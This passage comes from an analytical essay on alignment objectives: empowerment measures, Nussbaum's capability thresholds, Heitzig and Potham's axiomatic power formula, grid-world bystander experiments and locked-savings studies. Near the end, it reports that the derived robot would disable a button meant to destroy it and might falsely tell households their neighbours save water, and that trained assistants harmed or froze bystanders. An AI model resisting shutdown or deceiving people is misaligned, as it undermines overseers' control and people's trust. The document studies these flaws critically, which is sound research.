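| Who chooses them? | The designer, by describing states and setting a horizon | The public, for each purpose | Nussbaum, by an argument open to criticism; each country fills in the details |
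| How much does each count? | Equally, unless the designer adds weights | The public decides | Each is essential, and more of one does not make up for a lack of another |
| How much should people have? | As much as possible | No general answer; in 1979, equal basic capabilities | At least a threshold level of each |

The last row matters a great deal for an AI system. A system that maximises empowerment keeps adding options for a woman who says she has enough, whereas one with thresholds would stop once she reached the threshold for each central capability, without needing to learn her other preferences.

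Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, suggests why designers may still drift towards maximising. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward, so it fits moral theories based on maximising something, such as utilitarianism, more easily than theories that require only that people have enough, or that give people rights nobody may trade away. If Gabriel is right, the choice between a maximum and a threshold may depend more on the available training methods than on anyone's considered view of freedom.

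Thresholds also have drawbacks. Stein, in *Nussbaum*, objects on utilitarian grounds that Nussbaum's theory would require spending enormous sums on people whom the money helps very little, and that it offers no principle for choosing between people who are all below the threshold. Suppose an assistant has enough money either to slightly improve one severely ill patient's mobility or to teach 50 adults to read. If all 51 people are below a threshold, leaving any of them there is unjust under Nussbaum's theory, but the theory doesn't determine whom to help first. An empowerment objective would produce an answer, but only because its designer had already decided how to add up different people's options.

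### Nussbaum's claim to neutrality

Nussbaum believes that people with very different ideals can accept her list. She follows Rawls's later work and offers the list for political purposes only, as one part of morality that people can fit into their own religious or secular views. She also wants governments to secure capabilities and leave functionings to the individual. The Amish, for example, think it wrong to take part in political life. They would object to compulsory voting, but they support the right to vote, which they don't have to use.

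Nussbaum goes further and argues that a short list of capabilities is fairer than general praise of freedom. Mill and Raz held that autonomy is an essential part of a valuable life. A woman who belongs to an authoritarian religion cannot agree with that, and Nussbaum thinks a state built on their view would show the woman too little respect. But the woman might agree that every citizen should have certain specific freedoms, as long as nobody tells her that a life that uses them is better than hers.

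This reverses the usual argument for empowerment, in which leaving the list open is impartial and drawing one up means taking sides. A defender of empowerment can appeal to ignorance of people's aims instead of the value of autonomy, but that appeal no longer works if the woman has explained which freedoms she has no use for and the assistant keeps adding them.

Eric Nelson, a political theorist, argued in 2008 that the capabilities approach fails the test of neutrality that Sen and Nussbaum themselves accept. Begon's *Capabilities for All?* (2017) discusses his examples. Nussbaum includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction under bodily integrity, but a celibate may believe that sexual satisfaction is sinful. A misanthrope may see no value in other people's company. Descartes thought laughter could express hatred, and Hobbes thought it expressed vanity, so neither would have much use for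 a capability to laugh and play. A Christian Scientist may reject blood transfusions. Nelson adds that a person who considers sex sinful might have to help pay for someone else's Viagra. He traces the problem to Rawls, and he also doubts Rawls's claim that everyone wants primary goods.

Begon thinks that Nussbaum can answer most of these cases. A celibate man can recognise that sexual satisfaction has a place in other people's lives without wanting it for himself, and a Christian Scientist who refuses transfusions may still value health. The complaint about Viagra is also weaker than it looks, because taxpayers fund many things they disapprove of under any scheme. The complaint shows that the list is not neutral in its effects, but few people claim that it is.

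Her own examples are more damaging. Asexual people feel no sexual desire, so on her account they cannot have the capability for sexual satisfaction. Some autistic people find it hard to imagine another person's situation, an ability Nussbaum includes under affiliation. Many people in both groups consider their lives complete, but if Nussbaum is right that a dignified life requires these capabilities, they do not have dignified lives.

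Offering them an optional treatment would still insult them, because the reason for the offer would be that they lack something necessary to human dignity. Nussbaum calls it "expressive subordination" when a state publicly ranks some citizens below others, and Begon argues that the offer would do this. Her objection concerns neutrality of justification, the kind of neutrality Nussbaum most needs to preserve, and on this point it succeeds.

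Begon proposes to keep the areas of life on Nussbaum's list but drop the specific functionings. People would have a capability to control their sexual lives, their health or their senses, whatever they chose to do with that control. A celibate, an asexual person and a believer in free love could all want control over their sexual lives. For a deaf person, a capability to hear suggests a cochlear implant, while a capability to control her sensory experience could also entitle her to teaching in a suitable language, interpreters and visible traffic signals.

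Control in this sense is close to empowerment within a few chosen areas. Ian Carter, who proposed measuring freedom by physical change, would remove that restriction and, as far as possible, give people cash to spend on whatever capability they prefer. Begon replies that being entitled to health care does not entitle someone to the same amount of money for a Stradivarius. She also admits that her version assumes the value of autonomy, and she does not try to defend that assumption to people who reject liberalism. A religious conservative, for example, may accept that sexuality is important and still deny that each person should decide how to express it.

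Lowry's *Beyond Equality of What* instead concludes from the debate between Sen and Rawls that liberals cannot adequately answer Sen while remaining neutral in the conventional sense. On this view, anyone who thinks the cheerful disabled man has a claim to help must be prepared to judge that being able to move about matters more than some other things he might have.

### Adaptive preferences

The cheerful man also shows why Sen and Nussbaum do not settle these questions by asking people how satisfied they are. Sen found that women often adjust their preferences to their second-class status. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences, and a government that simply satisfied them would tend to preserve the conditions that produced them. Nussbaum concludes that people's basic entitlements should not depend entirely on what they currently want.

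This is one of the better arguments for an empowerment objective. An assistant that ignores preferences would help a man get out of his house even if he had long ago stopped wishing to. It would lose this advantage if its designer weighted goals by their popularity, because the weights would reflect preferences shaped by the same poor circumstances.

The harder problem is to tell an adaptive preference from an unusual one. Nussbaum holds that wanting the central capabilities is like a preference formed by learning, because it changes in only one direction. People who have learned to read do not wish to become illiterate again. This is persuasive about literacy, but a one-way change does not always mean that people have found something good. For example, few smartphone owners go back to a simpler phone, though some wish they could.

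The test also fails for people who cannot experience both conditions. An asexual person has never felt sexual desire, and most other adults don't know what it is like to live without it, so neither can say which life an informed person would choose. Begon quotes a description of autistic people who don't want a cure: "They want to be understood". To call this an adaptive preference, we would first have to show that their circumstances are bad, which is the point in dispute.

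### "Empowerment" in development work

People who work on poverty and women's rights have long used "empowerment" in a sense closer to Nussbaum's than to that of Klyubin and his co-authors. Kabeer's *Resources, Agency, Achievements* (1999) defines it as the process by which people who have been denied the ability to make strategic life choices gain that ability. Resources, agency and achievements all contribute to it.

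Channel capacity does not capture two parts of this definition. The first is the word "strategic", which separates choices such as whom to marry from choices such as what to cook. The second is the requirement that the person was previously denied such strategic choices. A banker who has always made his own decisions does not become empowered in Kabeer's sense when he buys a second house, although he has more options than before. BroadAgenda reports a talk in which Kabeer warned against confusing empowerment with paid work or higher living standards, which are good but do not necessarily challenge anyone's power.

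Empowerment in this sense can still be expressed as a number. The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) scores people on ten indicators, and its *WEAI Glossary* (2025) gives the example of a person who has adequate scores on only five and so counts as disempowered. The indicators and the cut-off are choices that critics can see. Kabeer asks whether such indicators measure what they are supposed to and whether the values behind them are appropriate. The same questions apply to a robot designer's list of states, but they are easier to overlook there because the list looks like a technical detail.

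### From capabilities to flourishing in AI

Ratti and Graves use Nussbaum's list to assess the ethics of particular AI tools. They consider a tool ethically controversial if it negatively affects a central capability. They do not assume that more capabilities are always better, since the capability to become a hitman does nothing for human flourishing. They ask an auditor to identify which central capabilities a tool affects, then examine the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine whether people can benefit. Suppose a hospital adopts a program that predicts which patients will fall ill. An accurate warning does little for the health of a patient who cannot afford treatment or take time off work. Testing the program's accuracy would not reveal this problem, nor would counting the options it formally offers.

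Gabriel is concerned with who should choose the values. He argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, whether or not those principles are true. He also considers having an AI system imitate good people or learn values from large amounts of data. These methods still require someone to decide which people are good and whose behaviour to include. Even without such data, the designer of an empowerment objective has to make a similar decision about which outcomes to count.

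Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) take the most openly value-laden position in *Positive Alignment*. They complain that AI safety research concentrates on preventing harm, as psychology once concentrated on mental illness, and they want AI systems that actively support human flourishing, which they define as health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships. Most of these are functionings rather than capabilities. A person who is free to make friends but has none would satisfy Nussbaum's requirement, but on this account she would still lack part of human flourishing.

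Laukkonen and colleagues recognise the danger of paternalism, so they propose letting users choose what the system should help them towards. One person might want an assistant that just follows instructions, while another might ask for one that holds her to her long-term goals. Laukkonen and colleagues call the second arrangement "consented guidance" and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", in which experts decide for her.

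This protects people from a developer's idea of the good life, but it brings back the problem of adaptive preferences. Sen's cheerful man might well choose the assistant that follows instructions, and then never ask it for a ramp. Suggesting one would rely on a view of what he needs, but if the assistant doesn't suggest it, the account of flourishing helps only people who already want more from life.

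### What a designer gains and loses by declaring values

A declared list is easier to criticise than an empowerment objective. Begon could point to the words "opportunities for sexual satisfaction" and explain whom they exclude, and Nussbaum could revise them. Someone who suspects that an empowerment objective neglects her way of life would have to examine how the system represents the world, and even then she might not find the cause. A list also lets a designer protect the vote or freedom of conscience directly, rather than hoping that a count of outcomes will favour them.

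A designer who openly lists what matters can no longer argue that the system suits everyone because it assumes nothing about what is good. People who reject an item on the list have a specific reason to distrust the assistant. Anything left off the list may also go unprotected, much as a possibility missing from a system's model does. And publishing a list is not the public reasoning that Sen had in mind, because a company can declare its values to a billion users without giving any of them a way to change those values.

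A designer could combine the two approaches by measuring empowerment separately within areas such as health, movement, work and political life, and having the assistant stop once a person has enough in each. The housebound man would get his ramp, because 512 television channels would not make up for being unable to leave the house. The assistant would not need to know where he wanted to go. But somebody would have to choose the areas and decide how much is enough, and a hermit who never wants to leave his cell could reasonably question the choice of movement.

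## Heitzig and Potham's derivation of a human power measure from axioms

A designer can also declare values as axioms and derive a measure of power from them. Heitzig and Potham state 36 axioms and prove which formulas follow, so their measure is only as neutral as the axioms. Because it covers whole populations, they also need axioms for questions that channel capacity leaves out, such as whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

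### Five formulas

The AI system, which Heitzig and Potham call the robot, has a model of how the world changes and of what each person would do if she had a given goal. A goal is a set of states of the world in which she would have what she wanted. The robot doesn't try to find out which goal she actually has.

The first formula gives her capability C to reach one goal:

C = 1 if she has already reached the goal; otherwise C = γ_h × (expected C one step later)

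Capability is the probability that she reaches the goal if she tries, multiplied by γ_h, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step she has to wait. For example, if she has an 80% chance of getting a job in two steps' time and γ_h is 0.9, her capability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65.

The second formula adds up her capabilities over all possible goals to give her individual power I, in bits:

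I = log₂ (sum over goals of C^ζ)

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so it reduces the weight of uncertain goals more than that of near-certain ones. If we ignore delays, a person who can be sure of reaching any of k goals has a power of log₂ k.

The third combines everyone's power at one moment:

P = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξ × I))

Here ξ (xi) sets how much inequality matters. When ξ is 1 and everyone's options are certain, each person adds 1 divided by the number of their options to a sum, and a smaller sum gives a higher P. Two people with four options each contribute 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so P is 1 bit. If one has seven options and the other has one, the sum is 1/7 + 1, and P falls to about −0.2 bits, although the total is still eight options.

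The last two formulas combine moments in time, and then possible futures:

T = −log₂ (sum over moments of γ_r^t × 2^(−η × P))

L = −log₂ (average over possible futures of 2^(−ρ × T))

Here t is the number of steps from now. The robot tends to choose actions that lead to a high L, but it does not always choose the one with the highest. Heitzig and Potham designed it this way because they expect the measure to miss some important aspects of power, and a robot that always maximized it could seriously damage those aspects.

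### Formal, pragmatic and ethical axioms

We group Heitzig and Potham's axioms by kind, which they do not do themselves. Formal axioms keep the measure mathematically well-behaved, pragmatic choices make the formulas simple or quick to compute, and ethical axioms specify what or who matters. The table gives the main examples.

| Step | Formal | Pragmatic | Ethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | Capability is zero only if the goal is out of reach | They use the simplest formula that the axioms allow | A goal still to be reached counts for less than one already reached |
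| All of a person's goals | An unreachable goal adds nothing; bits add up across unconnected parts of life | They suggest setting ζ at 2 | Every goal counts alike; reliable options count for more |
| All people | Small changes in anyone's power make small changes in the total | They combine people first and moments second | Only individuals' power counts; everyone counts alike; equality is better; a person with unlimited power has no weight |
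| All moments | Adding the same first moment to two histories does not change their order | They rank histories by P at each moment | Earlier power is better than later power |
| All possible futures | Only the probabilities of the futures matter | Setting ρ at 1 makes L easier to compute | Uncertainty is bad |

Some axioms are both formal and ethical. For example, one requires that the ranking of two situations not depend on people who have the same power in both. This is why the third formula is a simple sum, but it also means that a tenant's gain of one option counts the same whether her landlord has ten options or ten thousand. People who worry about domination will want to treat those cases differently. Heitzig and Potham say they did not study how one person's power affects another's.

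The assumption that only individuals' power counts would not satisfy the villagers who wanted to keep Sunday as a shared day of rest, since none of them could secure it alone. Heitzig and Potham mention also measuring what groups can achieve together as a possible remedy. Someone would then have to decide which groups to include.

### The neutrality axiom

One axiom, called "neutrality", makes a person's power depend only on how many of her possible goals she can reach and how reliably, not on which goals they are. Suppose two women can each reach fifty goals, which are the same except that one woman can attend Mass but not play golf and the other can play golf but not attend Mass. By this axiom they have equal power. The axiom resembles Pattanaik and Xu's assumption that all single options offer equal freedom. When every option is certain, the measure counts options, as Pattanaik and Xu's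 rule does.

The axiom is neutral between the goals on a list, but not between ways of life. The measure works better for people who want a little of everything than for people with a single aim. A woman whose one aim is to look after her sister has only one entry on the list. If the robot replaced that goal with two equally reachable ones, her measured power would go up.

A related axiom requires that power increase with the capability to reach any goal, including a cruel one. A man's ability to poison his neighbour therefore counts fully towards his power. The robot would normally refuse to help him, but only because the neighbour would lose more power than the man would gain. Nussbaum thought some freedoms were simply bad, and would not have counted such an ability at all.

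Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise between pure empowerment and the assistance game, in which the robot starts with equal weights and adjusts them as it learns what a person wants. This would help the woman with the sister. It has the usual drawback that the robot must infer preferences, though a designer could limit how quickly it does so.

### Reliable options and the length of a menu

Under the reliability axiom, shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases a person's power. By this standard, a woman who can choose between two guaranteed outcomes has more power than one who can only choose between two coin tosses. Heitzig and Potham prove that ζ must then be greater than 1, but any number above 1 satisfies the axioms.

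The value of ζ can determine where the robot would help someone live. Suppose a young woman could be sure of succeeding in either of two trades in her home town. In the city she could try any one of ten careers, with a 40% chance of succeeding at whichever she chose. Her power in the town is 1 bit for any value of ζ. Her power in the city is log₂ (10 × 0.4^ζ), which is 1.34 bits if ζ is 1.5 and 0.68 bits if it is 2. The robot would therefore favour the city at the lower value and the town at the higher one.

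Heitzig and Potham give three reasons for setting ζ to 2. First, it makes the measure symmetric. A person who fully controls which of k outcomes happens has power log₂ k, and with ζ at 2, a person has power of exactly −log₂ k if chance alone decides among them with equal odds. Second, it simplifies a related formula. Third, it makes the measure resemble a known quantity in information theory. These are good mathematical reasons, but they have no bearing on whether the young woman should take her chances in the city. Someone who would rather have ten long shots than two safe jobs can reasonably want a lower ζ.

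The same parameter determines how many options the robot should offer. Heitzig and Potham assume that people sometimes pick an option they did not want, and that this happens more often on longer menus. If a menu has k options, each leading to a different outcome, the person gets what she wants with probability

p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β measures how reliably she chooses. Her power is log₂ (k × p^ζ), so a longer menu adds outcomes but makes each one less certain. Her power is greatest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

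If β is 3, for example, she is about 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other particular one. The best menu then has about 19 options if ζ is 2, and about 10 if ζ is 3:

| Options on the menu | Chance that she gets what she wants | Power if ζ = 2 | Power if ζ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits | 0.79 bits |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 bits | 1.72 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 1.48 bits |
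| 50 | 29% | 2.08 bits | 0.30 bits |

This improves on channel capacity, under which the robot would offer as many options as it could. But with 19 options, she fails to get what she wants almost half the time. Being better at choosing doesn't help, because at ζ = 2 the best menu for a more reliable person is longer, and she too gets what she wants only about half the time. Someone choosing a medicine would surely prefer two options and a 95% chance of getting the one she wants, though a diner who enjoys surprises might be happy with the 19.

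The length of the menu also depends on the robot's estimate of her β. If the estimate is 1 instead of 3, the robot will offer her about two options when ζ is 2. She may resent that even if the estimate is correct.

Because the measure allows for human mistakes, it also leads the robot to ask for confirmation of unusual or irreversible orders. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who can order A or B and presses the wrong button 10% of the time. If γ_h is 0.99, asking her once to confirm raises her capability to get the one she wants from about 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower it slightly, because it adds delay and another chance to slip.

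### A person's last choice

Under the inequality axiom, moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one improves the total, as long as their positions do not reverse. Economists use a similar principle for income. Someone who believes people are entitled to whatever power they have fairly acquired will reject the axiom, no matter how the robot measures power.

Heitzig and Potham especially want to protect people who have very little choice left. Suppose Anna and Ben have two options each, which is 1 bit, and ξ is 1. They each contribute 1/2 to the sum, for a total of 1. If Anna loses one of her options, her contribution rises to 1, and Ben's stays above zero however many options he gains. The sum then exceeds 1, and a larger sum is worse, so no gain to Ben can make up for Anna's loss of her last bit of choice.

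This protection can fail when more than one other person gains. Suppose Carla also has two options, so that the sum starts at 1.5. If Anna loses an option while Ben and Carla each go from two options to five, the sum becomes 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, which the robot counts as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham connect the idea to minimal individual rights, and they concede that their aversion to inequality may look extreme. A defender of rights may find it too weak, since moderate gains for two people can outweigh Anna's loss.

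A higher ξ protects Anna against more people. Her last bit is safe from k others who started level with her if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, so a ξ of 2 protects her against three people and a ξ of 3 against seven. To protect her against a million, ξ would have to be about 20. But at that setting, the robot would reduce some 3,300 people from a thousand options to three to raise one person from two options to three. The axioms allow both low and high values of ξ, and very few people would be content with either.

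The measure also allows milder trade-offs. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* calculates that, with ξ at 1, taking one option from a person who has many is acceptable if someone with equally many gains at least two, or if someone with twice as many gains at least five. Exchange rates like these are easier to debate than a value for ξ, and a developer could publish them.

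### Earlier power and later power

Two axioms favour the near future. The first requires that goals a person has yet to reach count for less than goals she has reached, because goals can lose their relevance over time. This can heavily discount long-term goals. Suppose a man wants his village to still hold its festival in eighty years and can make certain that it does. If each step in the model is a year, γ_h is 0.95 and ζ is 2, this goal adds about 1/3,700 as much to his power as one he has already reached. If γ_h is 0.99, it adds about a fifth as much.

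Under the second, the impatience axiom, moving power from a later moment to an earlier one is an improvement, so γ_r must be less than 1. If γ_r is 0.99 a year, power a century from now has about 37% of the weight of power today. If γ_r is 0.95, it has less than 1%.

Many economists and philosophers would object. The economist Frank Ramsey thought it ethically indefensible to discount future enjoyments, as Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern recall in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (2018). In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen reports that moral philosophers broadly agree with Ramsey, but suspects that they have neglected reasons that depend on who is acting.

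The best-known argument for impatience gives Heitzig and Potham no reason to adopt their impatience axiom. Tjalling Koopmans argued on logical grounds that no satisfactory ranking of endless streams of welfare can treat all generations equally, and Kenneth Arrow accepted this, apparently with some reluctance. But Heitzig and Potham assume for simplicity that every history in their model ends, so the sums would be finite even if γ_r equaled 1, which the axiom rules out.

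A defender might reinterpret γ_r as the probability that humanity survives from one year to the next. Chichilnisky and colleagues recommend a discount of this kind, which treats people equally if they come to exist. But the robot's model of the world should already include the chance of extinction, so discounting for it would count it twice.

Heitzig does not seem to hold the value that the axiom expresses. In an online profile, he lists a zero discount rate for time, risk aversion and inequality aversion among his personal values. The formulas match the two aversions but not the zero discount rate. It is acceptable to adopt an axiom because it is standard in the literature, but a robot built on this one would put people alive today ahead of their great-grandchildren, and the proof does not justify that priority.

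### Where the axioms leave a choice

At some steps the axioms do not determine a single formula. Heitzig and Potham prove that they allow three kinds of formula for handling uncertainty. Suppose the robot can either secure a future with a T of 2 bits or gamble on a coin toss between 0 and 4 bits. Under a plain average, the gamble is worth 2 bits and the robot is indifferent. With ρ at 1 the gamble is worth 0.91 bits, so the robot declines it, and with ρ at −1 it is worth 3.09 bits, so the robot takes it. All three satisfy the axioms, and Heitzig and Potham choose a positive ρ because they want the robot to reduce uncertainty.

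The axioms for time also allow three kinds of formula, and Heitzig and Potham choose a positive η because they want the robot to even out power over time. In both cases they say openly that they based the choice on the behaviour they want.

Heitzig and Potham combine power across people within each year before combining the years. They choose this order for convenience, but it also has ethical consequences. Suppose Anna has 3 bits of power this year and 1 bit next year, while Ben has 1 bit this year and 3 bits next year. The robot assesses each year separately and ignores who has which amount, so it ranks this arrangement equal to one in which Anna has 3 bits and Ben has 1 bit in both years. Most people would think it fairer to take turns. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that first works out each person's power over a lifetime and then compares people. With ξ at 2 and both η and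 ρ at 1, that version favours taking turns. They note that economists usually combine people first, while philosophers of welfare tend to start with lifetimes.

Even after every formula is fixed, six numbers remain, which Heitzig and Potham call normative parameters:

| Parameter | Permitted values | Effect of a higher value | Who might want a lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ_h | Between 0 and 1 | Distant goals count for more | People who live from week to week |
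| γ_r | Between 0 and 1 | Power in the far future counts for more | People who put the living first |
| ζ | Above 1 | Reliable options count for more | People who like long shots |
| ξ | Above 0 | The least powerful get more protection | People who put overall progress ahead of equality |
| η | Above 0 | The robot tries harder to avoid periods of low power | A generation willing to make sacrifices for a later one |
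| ρ | Above 0 | The robot avoids gambles more | People who would risk a loss for a great gain |

The history of the formulas also shows how much the desired behaviour guided the derivation. *Model-Based Soft Maximization*, the 2025 version, contains most of the same formulas but few of the axioms. It pairs each thing Heitzig and Potham wanted with a design choice that would produce it. For example, they set ξ to at least 1 to protect a person's last bit of power. They called their use of a logarithm in the formula for individual power "somewhat arbitrary", whereas in the 2026 version it follows from the axiom that bits add up across unconnected parts of life.

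Heitzig and Potham found axioms for a formula they already liked, rather than starting from self-evident truths and deriving the formula from them. Working this way is respectable in mathematics, and it shows what a person who uses the formula is committed to.

### Who writes the list of goals

The neutrality axiom gives more weight to a way of life that has more entries in the list of possible goals, so the choice of list matters a great deal. Heitzig and Potham warn in an appendix that this choice can distort the measure, by mistake or by manipulation, because the list may split some goals into many more variants than others and make some much broader.

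Suppose a list has one entry for living a devout life and thirty for owning different models of car. If a woman can reach them all and then loses the chance to live devoutly, her power falls by only 0.05 bits. If the list instead splits the devout life into thirty entries for different devotional practices, and she loses all thirty, her power falls by one bit. A car manufacturer that helped to write the list would therefore have a reason to prefer the first version.

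The axioms require only that every state of the world satisfy at least one goal on the list. Heitzig and Potham expect that designers could draw up the rest of the list from what large language models have learned about human goals in general, which would avoid collecting data about any particular user. But the measure would then depend on statistics about what people want, so it could not be called free of preference data even in the most modest sense of "first principles".

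Their proposed fix is to do away with the separate list and treat every state in the robot's model as a possible goal. Individual power then follows from a formula that works backwards from the end of each history:

2^I(s) = 1 + γ_h^ζ × (sum over next states s′ of p(s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′))

Here p(s′) is the probability that the person gets to s′ if she tries. The 1 stands for the state she is already in. If she is certain to reach whichever of two final states she tries for, and γ_h is close to 1, the total is 1 + 2 = 3, and her power is about 1.6 bits. This is quicker to compute, and no one can lengthen the list by adding extra cars.

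The distortion can still arise from how the model describes states, however. If the model distinguishes ten versions of one of the two final states, the total becomes 1 + 11 = 12 and her power rises to about 3.6 bits. *Model-Based Soft Maximization* had already argued against identifying goals with single states because such goals "would not behave well" when someone refines the model. Few people could inspect such a model, whereas anyone could read the list that Heitzig and Potham replaced with it.

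### Whose power counts

*Model-Based Soft Maximization* reports one learning experiment, in a small grid where a locked door separates a person from most of the cells. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The result is encouraging, but the grid contained only one person, so the experiment tested none of the axioms about inequality.

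*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* adds a second person. In each of 400 randomly generated grids, an assistant served a user while a bystander pursued her own goals. The researchers trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. They tested four versions of the assistant with different abilities, each on 100 of the grids.

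| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost power: assistant increases user's empowerment | Bystander lost power: assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% of grids | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Across all conditions, bystanders lost power in 27% to 96% of the grids. Some lost it because the assistant occupied the cell they were trying to reach. Others began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them would not have helped the user.

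The figures are better for the empowerment objective than for its rival in every row, and clearly better in the last two. The researchers suggest that an assistant able to move any box has many ways to empower the user, so it is less likely to harm the bystander by accident. An assistant focused on the user's goal does the bystander little good with the same freedom. Where the assistant can also freeze the bystander, they point out that under the empowerment objective it assumes she moves at random, so it plans around her movements and has less reason to stop them. These are tiny grids with simulated people, so we can learn little from the figures about how often real assistants would do harm. They do show that increasing one person's options can harm others even when nobody intends it.

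The researchers also tried an objective that summed the user's and the bystander's empowerment with equal weight. In 106 grids where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's power, the joint objective increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But users reached their own goals significantly less often. The researchers say choosing the weights is difficult, with "no ground truth as to who to prioritize".

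Under Heitzig and Potham's axioms, everyone counts alike, which would surprise a customer. Suppose Anna buys a robot and has 16 options, while a stranger next door has two. With ξ at 1, giving Anna 16 more options reduces the sum by about 0.03, while giving the stranger a third option reduces it by about 0.17, so Anna's robot would help the stranger instead. Someone who thinks that we owe more to our own family, or that a machine should serve whoever paid for it, will object to this axiom.

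Heitzig and Potham mention a gentler arrangement, in which the robot works for its user so long as it does not reduce the long-term power of people as a whole. Anna would get her robot back, and her neighbour would have some protection. This is closer to how we treat other private property. A car's owner, for example, can use it for her own purposes but may not drive it over other people's gardens.

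Equal weight also leaves open who belongs to the population. The third formula sums a positive amount for each person, and P falls as the sum grows, so adding anyone with finite power lowers P. For ten people with eight options each, P is about −0.3 bits. If an eleventh person with eight options joins them, P falls to nearly −0.5, although nobody has lost any options. A robot that could influence the birth rate would have a reason to lower it. Heitzig and Potham expect such problems on a large scale, as well as disputes about who counts as human, and point out that theories of welfare have them too.

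### The defence from transparency

Heitzig and Potham have a good reply to all these objections, which is that their axioms make the value choices explicit enough to criticize. Anyone who dislikes the treatment of inequality can find the axiom responsible, reject it and see how the formulas change. A system that learns from people's preferences also depends on value choices, such as whom to ask and how to settle their disagreements. But training spreads the results of those choices across billions of numbers, and no critic can point to the ones that determine how much the system values a stranger's last option. The axioms also narrow the argument, because two people who accept all of them can say exactly where they still disagree, which may be over which of the permitted formulas to use, how to set the parameters, or what to put in the list of goals and the robot's model of the world.

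An explicit formula also lets people discover bad behaviour before they build anything. Heitzig and Potham worked out that their robot would usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that would destroy the robot. The second button gives people one more option, but pressing it would permanently remove whatever power the robot's help gave them. This reasoning would not reassure a community that wanted to live without robots.

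Heitzig and Potham also found that the robot might mislead people about one another if this helped people reach their goals. During a drought, for example, it might falsely tell every household that its neighbours are saving water, because each household will save more if it believes this. Nothing in the axioms makes honesty valuable in itself. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs, which would be another explicit value judgement.

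The defence is stronger for the formulas than for their inputs. The robot needs a model of the world and of how people behave, including their habits, social norms and how often they make mistakes. A designer would have to learn most of this from data, and Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to wishful thinking. A robot that underestimates how reliably old people choose will give them few options, and the designer will not be able to detect this error from any of the 36 axioms.

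Seeing the values does not give anyone a say in them, and the same is true of a published list of capabilities. Heitzig and Potham call for independent testing of their approach and a wide debate about whether AI systems should use measures like this, but a company that built such a robot would still set ξ itself.

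## Locked savings accounts: people who choose to have fewer options

Under Heitzig and Potham's axioms, a person's power rises with her ability to reach any goal, including one she would rather be unable to reach. Some people take steps to lose such abilities. A smoker asks his wife to hide the cigarettes, and a saver asks her bank to refuse early withdrawals. These people evidently believe that unwanted options can harm them, contrary to what defenders of empowerment assume.

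### A bank that turns its clients away

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested whether people want a locked savings account. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The bank then offered the new account to 710 of them, chosen at random. A client who opened one chose either a month or a target amount, and could not change that choice later. She could not withdraw anything until she reached it, except for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. The account paid 4% interest, the same as an ordinary one, so she earned nothing extra for accepting the restriction.

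An assistant that counts options would advise everybody to refuse the locked account, because the ordinary account allows everything the locked one does and also lets clients withdraw their money at any time. Yet 202 clients, or 28% of those offered a locked account, opened one, and 167 of them also bought a savings box that only the bank could unlock. Almost half of the 202 were saving for a celebration, such as Christmas or the local fiesta, and a fifth were saving for education.

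The survey offers a clue to their reasons. Respondents chose between a smaller sum now and a larger one in a month, then between the same smaller sum in six months and the larger one in seven. Someone who takes the smaller sum in the first choice but waits for the larger one in the second is likely to break her own plans. Women who answered this way were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account. Among men the difference was small and could easily be due to chance.

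After a year, the savings of clients picked for the offer had grown by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than those of a control group that the bank left alone, or about 81% of what they had at the start. This estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the gain over a third group, whom the bank had merely encouraged to save in ordinary accounts, could be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that more people saved. The offer raised the share of clients whose savings grew by more than 20%. That share was 10 percentage points higher than in the control group and 6 points higher than in the group that got only encouragement.

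Half of the locked accounts never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos. But 110 accounts with a chosen date reached it within the year, and clients left the money locked up for another term in 109 of them. Some may have forgotten about 100 pesos, but others had saved as much as 10,000 and gave up the higher interest on a time deposit to keep the lock.

### Locks that were too weak

John (2015), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested a stricter contract on the same island. Working with a different bank, she gave 913 people from low-income areas a savings plan and a free ordinary account. She then offered a random half of them a contract to deposit a fixed sum every week or two, with a penalty paid to charity if they stopped. Clients set the penalty themselves, above a minimum. She offered another quarter of the group an account that only restricted withdrawals, like the one Ashraf and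 colleagues had studied.

On average, the contract worked well. By the date they were saving for, people offered the contract had 585 pesos more in the bank than the control group, while people offered the withdrawal account had 148 pesos more. But of the 27% who signed the contract, 55% defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Among clients with the withdrawal account, 79% never made a second deposit. Those of them who had set a target amount therefore had their first deposit locked indefinitely, or until the bank's dormancy fees used it up.

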